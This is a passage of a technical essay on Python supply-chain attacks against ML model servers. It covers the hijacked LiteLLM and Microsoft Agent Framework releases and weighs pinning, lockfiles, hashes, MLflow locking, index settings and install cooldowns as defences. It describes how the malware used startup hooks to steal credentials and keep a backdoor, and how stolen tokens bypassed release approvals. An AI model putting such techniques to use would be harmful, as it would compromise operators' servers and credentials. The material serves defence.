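A model can bring in litellm the same way. MLflow can save programs written with DSPy, a library for building applications around language models, and DSPy's 2025 releases depend on litellm. The saved requirements list would normally name `dspy` but not litellm, which is a transitive dependency. Someone who checked the list after the attack could easily conclude that the server wasn't affected.

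The theft was large for such a short attack. Markovic (2026), in *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year*, reports that the security company Hudson Rock later analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of the stolen data and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of AWS, Samsung and Cisco.

### LiteLLM 1.107.0, October 2026

After the March attack, LiteLLM's developers moved releases to a separate repository and tightened the approval process, but an attacker got past these measures on 21 October.

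Wang (2026) gives the company's account in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*. On 27 May, someone accidentally committed the master key for an internal system to a public repository. Staff noticed quickly, erased the commit and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but never revoked the master key. The system ran coding agents and held a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. On 10 October, the attacker used the key to steal this token, which gave them control of every repository, and then stole two engineers' tokens.

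The attacker first tried to get a change approved under the release repository's strict rules. When that failed, they used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions and pointed the release process at a harmful repository. A release normally also needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. The company had relaxed this rule the same week to speed up bug fixes, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it. Wang concedes that the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the office-device rule anyway.

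Wang's account of how the attacker got in replaces an earlier explanation. The day after the attack, Markovic reported that the company suspected the attacker had exploited a recently patched flaw and taken the tokens from logs. That explanation still appears in articles from the first days.

*Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) reports that all seven wheels added `cook.pth`, `cook.py` and `sitecustomize.py` to `site-packages`. Whenever Python started, `cook.pth` ran `cook.py`, which collected SSH keys, cloud credentials, browser passwords and the keys in a LiteLLM gateway's database. It sent them to `litellm.dev`, an address chosen to resemble the project's own. Python also loads `sitecustomize.py` at startup, and this file started a background program. Every hour, the program looked up a server address in a file on GitHub, ran the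 stealer again, and downloaded and ran whatever code the server supplied.

The attacker could therefore steal credentials that reached a server hours after it installed the release. The attacker could also change what the program did long after PyPI had deleted the package.

Reading the project's source would not have revealed any of this. Singh did not find the added files in LiteLLM's public repository, and the source distribution on PyPI did not contain them either. The only visible change in that distribution was one line in a build settings file, `data = "cook"`, which made the build tool include an extra folder.

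The package was on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC, an hour and 44 minutes. The company also publishes Docker container images, and these remained available until 14:20 because staff had to wake the people who could remove them. According to Markovic, the harmful image carried the tags `latest`, `main-latest` and `main-stable` as well as its version number. A tag is a movable label, so an operator who had asked for `main-stable` months earlier could receive the new image at the next restart. That operator's server was exposed for 50 minutes longer than PyPI's users, even if it never ran pip.

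### Microsoft's Agent Framework, November 2026

On 17 November someone published two harmful versions of `agent-framework`, the main Python package of Agent Framework, Microsoft's toolkit for building AI agents. *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised*, an analysis for Wiz (Read, 2026), reports that version 1.26.1 appeared at 20:35 UTC and version 1.26.2 at 21:08, and that neither was available by 21:30. Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* puts the end of their availability at roughly 21:20, about 45 minutes after the first release.

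Nobody has publicly established how the attacker got in. Microsoft's repository had no matching release, and 1.26.1 existed only as a wheel, although the project normally publishes a source distribution too. Read infers from this that someone may have built the package elsewhere and uploaded it directly to PyPI. SafeDep's *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised Twice on PyPI* (2026) points to a maintainer account created the same day. The timing is suggestive but doesn't show who gave the account its rights. In *Microsoft Agent Framework repository update*, Taylor (2026) apologised on 25 November for taking the project's GitHub repository offline and called this "a necessary precaution".

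Both versions used startup hooks, `agent_framework_meta.pth` in 1.26.1 and `af_runtime_diag.pth` in 1.26.2, so an administrator who searched only for the first file would miss the second version. The package still depended on the genuine 1.26.0 core, and applications worked as usual. The attacker also set an environment variable that stopped the stealer from running again in child processes, which avoided the fault that had exposed the LiteLLM hook in March.

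The stealer suited model servers well, though its author seems to have mainly targeted automated build systems. It took environment variables with names containing `OPENAI` or `HF_`, Hugging Face tokens, and settings files under `/app` and `/workspace`, which containers often use. It also read the environment variables of up to 300 other processes, so keeping credentials out of the model's process didn't necessarily protect them. On Azure, Microsoft's cloud, it requested access tokens for services including storage and machine learning.

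KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* reports JFrog's finding that one of the attacker's token requests was malformed and wouldn't have worked. Read also confirmed that the attacker's free account on webhook.site, a public service for inspecting web requests, captured at most 50 requests.

That figure fits a rough calculation. Read gives about 41,000 downloads a week, or around 180 every 45 minutes on average. Many downloads are automated copies, and many users would have asked for an older version. The number of victims is still unknown, since one machine could send several requests and the service may have rejected others.

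KBY Technologies also reports that the attacker uploaded 1.26.2 after someone had withdrawn 1.26.1. As with Ultralytics, removing a harmful version didn't end the attacker's access. An administrator who saw 1.26.1 disappear and restarted a server to get a clean copy could have installed 1.26.2.

### Why each installation is a new draw

In all four cases the victims could have had an honest requirements file and spelt every name correctly. A user was exposed if their installer requested the package while a harmful release was available and the requirement accepted that release. With Aikido's example requirement, `agent-framework>=1.26`, an installer would get 1.26.0 before the attack, 1.26.1 during it and 1.26.0 again afterwards, even though the requirements file stayed the same.

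A serving tool that installs packages when it loads a model queries PyPI each time it builds an environment, so it can install a newly released harmful version only while that version is available. A server that installed its packages at 11:30 UTC on 21 October and kept running did not install LiteLLM 1.107.0, but a copy of the same server started at noon to handle extra traffic could have.

The chance of infection depends on how many installations fall within that window. Suppose a company runs a support assistant on 20 servers. Each one starts from a fresh container and installs an unpinned litellm, and because of failures, updates and changes in traffic, each is replaced once a day on average. That makes 20 installations a day. The LiteLLM window lasted 104 minutes, so the expected number of installations within it is:

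```
20 × 104 / 1440 = 1.44
```

If the restarts happen independently and at random times, the probability of at least one installation in the window is 1 − e^(−1.44), or about 76%. One installation may be enough for an attacker, since the servers probably share the same cloud credentials.

The table shows the same calculation for three of the releases. The installation rates are invented, and every case assumes that the requirement allows the harmful version.

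| Harmful release | Time available | One installation a week | One a day | Twenty a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Framework 1.26.1 and 1.26.2 | About 45 minutes | 0.4% | 3% | 46% |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI | 104 minutes | 1% | 7% | 76% |
| Ultralytics 8.3.41 | About 12 hours | 7% | 39% | Over 99.9% |

An automatically scaled service installs packages so often that it has close to an even chance of installing a harmful one, even if that package is available for only 45 minutes. The company running it therefore can't regard any single attack as bad luck, as a researcher with one server that rarely restarts reasonably could.

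Real restarts are less evenly spread than this. Services add servers when traffic rises, and the Agent Framework attack took place during the afternoon in the eastern United States. Some companies restart all their servers on a schedule. A service that replaced all its servers at 03:00 UTC would have avoided both Agent Framework releases and LiteLLM 1.107.0, but all of its servers could have installed Ultralytics 8.3.41. The average risk may be the same as with random restarts, but each harmful release could reach either all of the servers or none.

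Installing packages while building an image reduces the number of installs. If the company with 20 servers builds one image a week, it installs the packages once a week instead of 140 times, with about a 1% chance of doing so during the LiteLLM window. A bad image would infect all 20 servers and every copy started from it later, but the expected number of infected servers still falls from about 1.4 to 0.2. MLflow's reuse of existing environments has a similar effect on a single machine that keeps its disk, but not on a container that starts empty.

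When PyPI's administrators delete a harmful release, they protect only new installations. Copies already on servers stay there, and their startup hooks continue to run. MLflow will reuse an infected environment for as long as the model's list of packages stays the same. Removing the package with pip can make matters worse. KBY Technologies cites JFrog's warning that `pip uninstall` starts Python, which runs the Agent Framework hook again. The Korean forum post likewise advises LiteLLM users to delete the harmful files before they use pip to install a clean version. For a model server, it is usually simpler to discard the whole environment and build a new one from a version known to be clean. The operator still has to replace every credential that the old server could read.

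## What do version pins, lockfiles and hashes each prevent?

Repeated installations are risky because pip can install different files each time. A developer can limit this variation by adding to the requirements file the versions of the packages that the model uses, then the versions of all their dependencies, then a digest of every file. Each addition stops attacks that the previous one misses, but none helps if the file already listed the harmful package when the developer wrote it.

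### One environment, fixed in four steps

Suppose a small version of the customer-churn model needs only scikit-learn and cloudpickle. Scikit-learn brings in numpy, scipy, joblib and threadpoolctl, so the environment has six packages. (The example leaves out MLflow, which has many dependencies of its own.) The simplest requirements file gives two names:

```
scikit-learn
cloudpickle
```

With this file, pip normally installs the newest suitable release of each of the six packages, so it can install a hijacked release of any of them.

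In the second version, the developer pins the two direct packages:

```
scikit-learn==1.3.2
cloudpickle==3.0.0
```

Pinning scikit-learn protects the server from new releases of scikit-learn but not of its dependencies, such as joblib. *MHub.ai* (2026), which describes a platform for medical imaging models, points out that pinning each dependency works only if those packages also pin their own dependencies. Model developers usually can't control that. For example, pinning `dspy` alone would not have kept out the harmful LiteLLM releases.

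The third version pins everything, using versions from MLflow's documentation:

```
cloudpickle==3.0.0
joblib==1.3.2
numpy==1.24.3
scikit-learn==1.3.2
scipy==1.11.4
threadpoolctl==3.2.0
```

This is already a simple lockfile. Nobody can change the environment by publishing a new version of one of the six packages. But publishers choose their own version numbers. If pip searches two indexes, they can offer different files as joblib 1.3.2, and both files satisfy the pin. The torchtriton attacker relied on this. Some private index software also lets a publisher replace a file without changing its version number.

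The fourth version identifies the files themselves. Here are two of its entries, with descriptions in place of the digests:

```
scikit-learn==1.3.2 \
    --hash=sha256:<digest of the Linux wheel> \
    --hash=sha256:<digest of the macOS wheel>
cloudpickle==3.0.0 \
    --hash=sha256:<digest of the wheel>
```

A digest, or hash, is a short string computed from a file's contents. Changing the file changes the digest, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same SHA-256 digest. An attacker can copy joblib's name and version number but can't give a harmful file the genuine file's digest.

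### How pip checks hashes

A single `--hash` entry switches pip into hash-checking mode for the whole installation. Every package, including transitive dependencies, must then have a hash and be specified by an exact version, a URL or a local path. If a developer lists scikit-learn but leaves out its dependency threadpoolctl, pip stops with an error. According to pip's documentation, this is because an attacker could otherwise send harmful code through any package without a hash.

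One version of a package can have several permitted hashes because it can consist of several files, each with its own hash. Scikit-learn, for example, has many wheels and a source distribution. Pip accepts any file that matches one of the hashes listed for the package. If a developer records only the hash of the macOS wheel, pip will reject the correct wheel on a Linux server.

PyPI supplies a digest with each download URL, but pip uses it only to detect damaged downloads. That digest doesn't satisfy the hash requirement, because an attacker who controls an index can supply a harmful file with a matching digest. The trusted digest must be in the requirements file before the download starts.

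Hashes don't cover the build tools that pip downloads to build a source distribution. According to *Announcement* (2026) from PyPA, the group that maintains pip, constraints files stopped affecting these tools in pip 26.2, and limiting the tools' versions now requires `--build-constraint`. pip's developers recommend combining hash checking with `--only-binary :all:`, which avoids the build by refusing source distributions.

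An operator can also run pip with `--require-hashes`, which makes it reject a requirements file that has no hashes. This catches publishers who carelessly leave hashes out, but it doesn't stop malicious ones, since anyone who can add a package to the file can also add its hash.

pip 26.2 also introduced an option that relaxes the rule. With `--no-require-hashes`, pip checks the hashes that are present and accepts packages without them. The option helps developers who need a local directory or a Git repository, neither of which works in hash-checking mode. But it also means that one forgotten hash no longer stops the installation.

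uv is this permissive by default. uv's source code describes its normal mode as checking hashes where they exist and ignoring missing ones. If five of the six packages have hashes, pip refuses to install any of them, while uv installs all six and leaves one unchecked. Users of uv have to add `--require-hashes` to get pip's stricter behaviour.

### The main lockfile formats

A hashed requirements file is the easiest format to use with existing serving tools, since they can pass it to pip like any other requirements file. MLflow's *Secure Installs* shows how to make one with pip-compile, from the pip-tools project. The developer lists the direct packages in `requirements.in` and runs `pip-compile --generate-hashes`, which adds the transitive dependencies and digests. This advice is for people installing MLflow itself, and MLflow doesn't use this method when it writes a model's list of packages.

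uv's own lockfile, `uv.lock`, covers several operating systems and Python versions at once. It records the digests of the permitted files and the index that supplied each package. For a package from Git, it records the exact commit, so later changes to a branch have no effect until someone updates the lock. Only uv can read this format. uv can convert it to a requirements file for pip, but the result no longer ties each package to its index.

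The standard format, `pylock.toml`, is meant to end this dependence on a single tool. Python's developers defined it in a design document called PEP 751. An entry for one of the six packages looks roughly like this:

```
lock-version = "1.0"
created-by = "pip"

[[packages]]
name = "threadpoolctl"
version = "3.2.0"

[[packages.wheels]]
name = "threadpoolctl-3.2.0-py3-none-any.whl"
url = "<address of the file>"

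[packages.wheels.hashes]
sha256 = "<digest of the file>"
```

Because the entry gives the file's address as well as its digest, an installer doesn't have to search two indexes and choose between them.

Support for `pylock.toml` is growing but incomplete. pip can create the file with `pip lock` and, since version 26.1, install from it with `pip install -r pylock.toml`. InfoQ (2026) reports that pip's developers call this installation option experimental, may remove it without notice and plan a separate `pip sync` command. *Help me shake out pip-lock*, a forum post from mid-2026, reports that uv and PDM, another package manager, also support the file, though uv still gave a warning. Its author was also proposing a command for pip-tools.

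According to Pipenv's *PEP 751 pylock.toml Support*, if a project contains both Pipenv's older lockfile and a `pylock.toml`, Pipenv uses the `pylock.toml`. Someone who can add a `pylock.toml` can therefore change what Pipenv installs without touching the lockfile that reviewers are used to checking.

Astral plans to keep `uv.lock` for uv's own projects because the standard format, `pylock.toml`, can't express some of uv's features. MLflow's documentation doesn't list `pylock.toml` among the files it writes, so for now a developer who wants to lock an MLflow model has to use another format.

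For a conda environment, `conda list --explicit` prints the URL of every conda package, and conda can rebuild the environment from that list. The list works on only one platform and omits packages that pip installed. The program conda-lock writes a lockfile with hashes that can cover several platforms and include pip packages.

MLflow's conda mode builds the environment from `conda.yaml`, which normally doesn't pin the dependencies of the conda packages it lists. Even the entry for pip sets only an upper limit, such as `pip<=23.3.2`. According to a comment in MLflow's source code, new pip releases reach conda-forge late, so an exact pin could make the installation fail.

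### What MLflow can lock

MLflow's default list corresponds to the second step above, with pins on the direct packages only. It has two optional ways to record more.

If a user sets the environment variable `MLFLOW_LOCK_MODEL_DEPENDENCIES` to `true` before saving a model, MLflow passes its list of required packages to `uv pip compile` and saves the result as `requirements.txt`. The command is set to choose versions that work across platforms, but not to record hashes. When someone serves the model, pip therefore has to install the recorded versions but can accept any file with the right package name and version number.

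MLflow has uv work out these versions again from the short list instead of copying them from the developer's environment, so they may differ from the installed ones, according to its documentation. A developer who tested the model with joblib 1.3.2 could end up with a lock that contains a release published that morning, which nobody has tried with the model and which could be hijacked. The developer can partly prevent this by saving the installed versions in a file and setting `PIP_CONSTRAINT` to its path. According to the source code, MLflow then makes uv keep to those versions, provided the developer hasn't given MLflow other constraints.

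Locking can also fail without the developer noticing. If uv isn't installed, MLflow saves the ordinary list instead and records the skipped step only in its debug log, which most people never see. If uv is installed but can't find a solution, MLflow warns the developer and saves the ordinary list. MLflow doesn't try to lock when the developer supplies a complete conda environment.

Locking also depends on the MLflow version. The documentation lists the locking option as new in MLflow 2.16.0, but in the 2.17.2 source code, the module that now handles locking doesn't import the setting. The safest check is to open the saved `requirements.txt`, which in current versions contains the comment `# Locked requirements` if locking succeeded.

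The second option uses a lockfile that already exists. MLflow added support for uv projects in version 3.11.1, according to NewReleases, which copies release notes. MLflow exports the project's pinned packages to `requirements.txt` and copies `uv.lock` and `pyproject.toml` into the model's folder. The lockfile contains the versions that the developer chose earlier and may have tested. MLflow still labels this feature experimental.

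The guarantees of `uv.lock` depend on how the operator serves the model. With uv as the environment manager, `uv sync` can restore the environment from that file and check each package file's digest. The default manager, virtualenv, uses pip, which doesn't read `uv.lock`. pip installs from the exported `requirements.txt` instead, which MLflow's documentation describes as pinned without mentioning hashes. An operator who uses virtualenv should look for `--hash` entries in that file before assuming that pip will check any digests.

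This option needs uv 0.6.10 or later when the developer saves the model. Without that version, MLflow logs a warning, infers packages from imports instead, and saves pins for only the direct packages. A developer can tell MLflow to leave `uv.lock` out of the model's folder, but then nobody can restore from it.

A third route, judging from the source code, is to pass MLflow a hashed requirements file through `pip_requirements`, since MLflow allows for hashes in the entries. The file needs to include `mlflow` itself with a hash. Otherwise MLflow adds its own unhashed line, and pip rejects the whole list. Listing the smaller package `mlflow-skinny` instead isn't enough, because MLflow doesn't recognise that name when a hash follows it. Turning on automatic locking as well would probably lose the hashes, because MLflow replaces the list with uv's output.

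Even this route doesn't cover pip, setuptools and wheel, because MLflow writes their versions to `python_env.yaml` without hashes. If an operator forces hash checking on every pip command, installing these three will probably fail unless someone adds hashes to that file too.

### Which attacks each measure stops

The table applies the four steps to the attacks described above. "Earlier" means that the attacker published the harmful release before the developer fixed the list, and "later" means after. The last column assumes that the developer recorded the digests of the intended files.

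| Attack | Names only | Direct packages pinned | All packages pinned | All pinned and hashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike name already on the list | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped |
| Dependency confusion with a higher version | Not stopped | Stopped for direct packages | Stopped | Stopped |
| Dependency confusion with the same version | Not stopped | Not reliably stopped | Not reliably stopped | Stopped |
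| Hijacked release, published later | Not stopped | Stopped for direct packages | Stopped | Stopped |
| Hijacked release, published earlier and on the list | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped |
| Hostile author of the model's list | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped |

Pinning all the packages gives the largest improvement for most models, because it blocks the way the recent hijacked releases were installed. Hashes matter most when the installer uses more than one index, or when someone other than the developer can replace files on an index. A company that installs only from PyPI benefits less from hashes, though they would still catch a harmful file from a mirror or a compromised server along the way.

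A full lock made the day before the attack would have protected a server from LiteLLM 1.107.0, but one made during the 104 minutes when that release was on PyPI could have pinned the harmful version.

### A lockfile can preserve an attack

Matching hashes show that two files are the same, but not that either is safe. If the developer locks an environment while a hijacked release is the newest one, every server that uses the lock will try to install that release, and the file will pass the hash check. Once PyPI's administrators delete the release, new installations from PyPI will fail, which alerts users to the problem, but a company whose internal mirror has kept the file won't get that warning.

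A lockfile also doesn't protect users from a malicious publisher who writes it. The publisher can list every package with an exact version and a correct hash, which may make the list look more careful than most, and still include a package that steals credentials.

A hostile author can also choose not to lock anything. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), which examines add-ons for AI agents, describes a demonstration by SafeDep in which a Python script named an unpinned dependency in its header. The attacker could wait until the script passed review, then publish a harmful version of the dependency, which `uv run` would install.

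*Towards Secure Agent Skills* concludes that pins or lockfiles would prevent this attack with almost no effort from the author. But the author here is the attacker and has no reason to add them. Whoever receives the script or model has to create the lockfile, ideally before reviewing the packages, so that the server later installs the same files that someone reviewed.

Signing the model has the same weakness. A digital signature lets the recipient check who signed a set of files and whether anyone has changed them since. In the earlier example, where an intruder changed one line in the registry's storage, a signature would reveal the change as long as the serving tool checked it and the intruder couldn't make a new one. But if the signer's own list names a harmful package, the signature is still valid.

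A signature on the folder doesn't directly cover packages that pip downloads from elsewhere. If the signed requirements file lists only `scikit-learn`, pip can install different code from one month to the next while the signature remains valid. If the file includes a hash for every package, installing different code requires changing the file, which invalidates the signature. Neither hashes nor a signature gives any reason to trust the packages in the first place.

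### Pinned packages keep their known flaws

A pin blocks both harmful updates and security fixes. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories*, collected the GitHub repositories of 52 open language models to see how often they specify packages with known flaws. By their main count, 33 had a `requirements.txt` or `setup.py`, although another part of the study gives 30. Of the 33, 25 (75.8%) allowed or required at least one vulnerable version.

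The projects showed few signs of regular maintenance. Only nine of the 52 had merged a change related to a vulnerability. StarCoder, a model for writing code, pinned tqdm and transformers to versions with known flaws.

Liu and colleagues found flaws in 19.8% of exact pins and 28.5% of ranges, but this difference doesn't establish their conclusion that loose requirements increase the risk. They counted a range as vulnerable if it included any vulnerable version, but pip normally installs the newest version in the range, which may already have the fix. With an exact pin, pip has to install the pinned version even if it is flawed. The comparison also doesn't measure whether an attacker could reach the flaw through the model, and the most common type of flaw in the study was denial of service, which makes a program stop responding.

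The sample is small, and the researchers left out models that exist only on Hugging Face, so the percentages don't describe all model files. For people who keep old environments, a more worrying result is that half the flaws became public more than 56.2 months after the first affected release. Even if a package has no known flaws when someone pins it, researchers can find several that were already there during the life of the model.

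Some vulnerabilities come from pins deeper in the dependency tree. *PyPitfall* (2025) examined the dependency data of 378,573 PyPI packages and found 4,655 that explicitly required a vulnerable version of another package, and another 141,044 that allowed one. If a model needs a package that requires a vulnerable version, the model's developer can't simply upgrade the vulnerable dependency. They have to replace the package that requires it, override that package's stated requirements or wait for its maintainers to change them.

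### Does pinning help on balance?

The most detailed evidence comes from npm, the JavaScript package system. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) reconstructed what npm would have installed for 10,000 npm packages and 10,000 GitHub projects at five dates over a year, then repeated this with every version range in their direct dependencies replaced by an exact version.

With pins, the average number of vulnerable dependencies rose from 2.13 to 2.70, and that of outdated direct dependencies from 5.96 to 8.78. Pins added little protection against malicious updates. The average number of links between packages that still accepted new versions, any of which could let in a malicious update, fell only from 432 to 428.

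The benefit depended on the size of the project. In their statistical model, the effect of pinning is:

```
change in ln(open links + 1) = −0.519 + 0.084 × ln(number of dependencies)
```

For a project with 10 dependencies, this means roughly 28% fewer open links, and for one with 100, about 12% fewer. In the study's calculations, the benefit disappears at 498 dependencies, and beyond that pinning leaves more links open than before. npm can install several versions of the same package side by side, and conflicting pins make it do so more often. Each extra copy can bring its own dependencies.

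pip installs only one version of a package in an environment, so it doesn't have this problem. He and colleagues expect direct pins outside npm to give a small benefit instead of doing harm, but with more trouble from conflicting requirements. Their count also treats every package as equally likely to deliver an attack. Ultralytics, LiteLLM and Agent Framework are all packages that developers often list directly, and an exact pin to a clean version would have protected those developers. Finally, the simulation assumes that nobody updates a pin for a whole year, which makes the costs look higher than they would be for a team with a regular schedule.

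The study's title therefore overstates its case against pinning in model servers. He and colleagues argue against pinning only the direct packages, which is what MLflow does by default, and recommend that applications lock all their dependencies. A model server is an application in this sense because no other package depends on it.

A full lock still has drawbacks. Gamage, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *The Design Space of Lockfiles Across Package Managers*, interviewed 15 developers, who generally valued lockfiles but complained that they were hard to read and delayed updates. Readability matters for security. Willison (2026) ran `pip lock` on two packages and got a 519-line file, in which a reviewer could easily miss one changed address and digest.

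For a service that installs packages many times a day, a full lock is probably worth these drawbacks. It removes nearly all the risk from new hijacked releases, and fixes for known flaws can wait for a planned update unless they are urgent. Someone does have to do that update. uv can upgrade a single locked package with `uv lock --upgrade-package`, which leaves a smaller change to review than rebuilding the whole list. The developer should test the model's predictions afterwards. *MHub.ai* notes that an unexpected update to one dependency can change the output of an entire pipeline, and its developers check that each model gives consistent results when they rebuild its container image.

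### GPU builds and other platforms

Locks are harder to use when the developer's machine differs from the server. According to ManKier's *pip3.15-lock*, a copy of pip's manual page, the result of `pip lock` is guaranteed only for the current Python version and platform. A lock made on a Mac may therefore fail on a Linux server. uv's cross-platform locks avoid some of these failures by recording the conditions under which each entry applies. In one of Astral's examples, one lock contains numpy 1.24.4 for Python 3.8 and 2.2.0 for Python 3.10 onward.

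PyTorch has no source distribution, so pip can't install it if no wheel fits the server. When uv makes a cross-platform lock, it requires at least one wheel for the chosen Python version, but by default that wheel could be for the wrong operating system. Developers can use the `required-environments` setting to make uv require a wheel for a specific platform, such as Linux on an Intel processor.

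The `+cu128` label in a version such as `torch==2.7.1+cu128` identifies a build that uses CUDA 12.8, Nvidia's GPU software. If MLflow finds this entry in `uv.lock` and a plain `torch==2.7.1` elsewhere, it keeps the plain version, because PyPI can supply it, and records the change only in the debug log. The server may then install a different build from the one the developer tested. If the label is kept, pip needs PyTorch's index as well as PyPI, which creates a risk of dependency confusion.

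Some GPU packages also need a build on the server. An example from Astral's documentation is flash-attn, a library that speeds up language models. For older versions, uv had to run the package's build code, with PyTorch already installed, to find out what else the package needed. An operator who refuses source distributions can install such a package only by building a wheel in advance. If the operator allows the build, a hash can identify the source code but not the program that the server compiles from it.

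These problems are common. *From Release to Adoption* (2025) lists 118 difficulties with software environments that developers met when reusing trained models. Incompatible dependencies accounted for 42 of them, and others involved required versions that were no longer available. When a locked model won't start, people are tempted to remove protections, because the quickest fix is often to loosen a pin or delete the hashes. Creating the lock inside the same container image that will run the model avoids many of these failures, because pip or uv then chooses files for the server's Python version and operating system.

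## What else can limit the harm of installing a model's packages?

Locking a model's packages keeps them from changing, but someone still has to choose safe ones, and a harmful package that gets installed can use whatever access the server has. Operators can reduce both risks by restricting which indexes pip searches, which releases it accepts, where it runs and what the installed code can reach.

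### One index or several

The simplest protection against dependency confusion is to use a single index, so that pip never finds two different packages with the same name. A company with private packages can do this by running a server such as devpi or Artifactory, which supplies the company's packages and fetches the rest from PyPI. According to Python's *PEP 766*, this protects users only if that server is their sole index, and some users can't run or configure one.

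A stricter server supplies only packages on an approved list. It would block `deepseeek` and most names that language models invent, because nobody would have approved them. It wouldn't block a hijacked release of litellm unless the list also specified which versions were allowed. Someone also has to handle requests for new packages, and data scientists who wait days for an answer will look for a way around the list.

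Anyone who runs a mirror has to copy PyPI's deletions as well as its new releases. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026), which tests a malware detector called PyGuard, reports more than 4,500 malicious packages on PyPI's major mirrors. The Tsinghua mirror alone had over 2,010 affected versions.

A model's requirements file can override the operator's choice of index with an `--index-url` line or a package's web address. A firewall that lets the build machine reach only the company's server blocks both.

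With uv, the company can keep two indexes more safely, because uv stops at the first one that has the package. But if someone deletes `churn-features` from the private index, uv goes on to PyPI. If the private index rejects uv's password, uv stops with an error. However, Astral warns that when a request has no login, some index servers, such as GitLab's, forward it to a public index. Setting `authenticate = "always"` for the private index makes uv stop if it has no credentials.

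The company can also tie a package to one index in `pyproject.toml`:

```
[tool.uv.sources]
churn-features = { index = "company" }

[[tool.uv.index]]
name = "company"
url = "<company's private index>"
explicit = true
```

uv then takes `churn-features` only from the company's index. The `explicit` setting stops uv from taking any other package from there, which limits the damage if an attacker breaks into that index. These settings protect the developer who creates the lock, but not a server that receives only the resulting `requirements.txt`.

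### The rejected standard for matching names

In *PEP 708*, Stufft (2023) proposed a protection that wouldn't depend on each user's settings. An installer that found the same package name on two indexes would stop with an error unless the indexes marked both copies as belonging to one project. A mirror's operator could declare that its copy "tracks" the original. A project's owner could also list several locations, but installers would trust the list only if it was the same at every location.

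Under this rule, pip would have stopped when it found torchtriton on both PyPI and PyTorch's index. That would have kept the malware out, but it would also have let a stranger break everyone's installation by registering the name on PyPI. Stufft anticipated this problem and recommended that installers let users choose the index for each package.

Paul Moore, who had the authority to decide on the proposal, accepted it provisionally. In the acceptance thread, also titled *PEP 708*, Moore pointed out that it didn't require installers to use the new data, and so asked for working versions in PyPI, pip and one other index before final approval. Nearly three years later only PyPI had one, and Moore rejected the proposal in 2026.

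Few people had used PyPI's version correctly. In *Proposal*, the forum thread about the rejection, a PyPI administrator counted 880 entries in the new field. Only 13 pointed to an index, and seven of those came from one user. Most of the other 867 linked to source code. Index operators had little reason to supply the data, and installer developers had little reason to use it, until the other group acted first.

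Moore hopes that index priority, which uv uses, will work better, and wrote that pip's developers plan to add it. Another participant objected that index priority requires every affected user to configure fiddly settings.

Companies can also register their internal names on PyPI, as PyTorch's developers did with `pytorch-triton`. This reveals the names, and Stufft warns that it may not be possible if a name is too generic or the index forbids defensive registration. *PEP 752* (Lev and Potiuk, 2024) proposes letting organisations reserve a prefix for future packages, and *PEP 755* (Lev, 2024) sets out how PyPI would apply this. Both proposals were still drafts in September 2026. Reserving `pytorch-` would protect `pytorch-triton` and any later names with that prefix, but it wouldn't have protected `torchtriton`.

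### Waiting before accepting a release

Ultralytics 8.3.41, LiteLLM 1.107.0 and the two Agent Framework releases each disappeared from PyPI within about twelve hours of being uploaded. An installer that ignored anything less than a week old would have skipped all of them.

The two main installers, pip and uv, now offer such a waiting period, often called a cooldown. For a seven-day wait, the option is `--uploaded-prior-to P7D` in pip and `--exclude-newer P7D` in uv, according to *Dependency cooldown* in the documentation for pipx, a tool for installing Python programs. pip has accepted durations like this since version 26.1. Willison (2026) tried pip's option three days after releasing version 0.31 of the package `llm`. With the wait set to four days, pip installed version 0.30.

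uv checks the upload time of each file, not the date of the release. That matters because, until recently, a project's maintainers could add files to a release years after publishing it. An attacker with a stolen publishing token could therefore have added a harmful wheel to an old version, and a server that pinned that version without hashes might have installed it. PyPI now refuses new files for releases more than 14 days old. PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) says its administrators know of no attack that used this method, but also advises users not to rely on the restriction yet.

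The best-known case for waiting comes from William Woodruff, who examined ten prominent supply-chain attacks from 2024 and 2025. *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* (Brockmeier, 2026) reports that he found attackers usually had less than a week before someone detected the attack, and estimated that a wait would cut exposure by 80–90%. The estimate is probably too high for malware in general, because it is based only on attacks that somebody noticed. *CHASE* (2026) mentions a package that stole Amazon cloud credentials and was downloaded 37,100 times. It stayed on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024, so no practical waiting period would have stopped it. Datadog Security Labs' *Dependency cooldowns* adds that attackers can delay their code's harmful actions until the wait is over.

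Someone also has to detect the attack in the meantime. Paterson (2026) argues in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that people who wait are using everyone else as unpaid testers. Woodruff replies that people who wait rely mainly on security companies, which have a financial reason to find malware quickly. In the thread that carlana started about Paterson's article, Woodruff cites the LiteLLM attack as one that scanning found without needing victims.

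The March LiteLLM attack is a poor example of Woodruff's argument. Trend Micro's *Your AI stack just handed over your root keys* credits its discovery to the fault that crashed a machine and concludes, "We got lucky." Positive Technologies' work on the DeepSeek imitations is a better example, since PyPI's administrators removed those packages within about an hour. A company that waits benefits from both kinds of discovery, but it can't count on either to catch a quiet attack on an obscure package.

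Paterson would prefer PyPI to hold every new release for a few days before distributing it, as the Debian operating system's developers do before moving packages into their testing version. Security companies could scan the release during that time, and a notice could alert maintainers to a release they hadn't made. Woodruff agrees this would be better but thinks it would be hard to take instant distribution away from developers. In *Pre-Pep*, a forum discussion about staged releases, one participant suggested a delay of five minutes for automated scans. PyPI has few people to review anything by hand. According to Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Bernát Gábor's Recap of the 2026 Python Packaging Summit*, it has one funded full-time safety engineer, and the rate of new projects has roughly tripled since 2024.

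Waiting to install new releases usually has little downside for a model server, because few models need this week's release. The main drawback is that security fixes arrive later. With uv, an operator can exempt one package from the wait to get an urgent fix.

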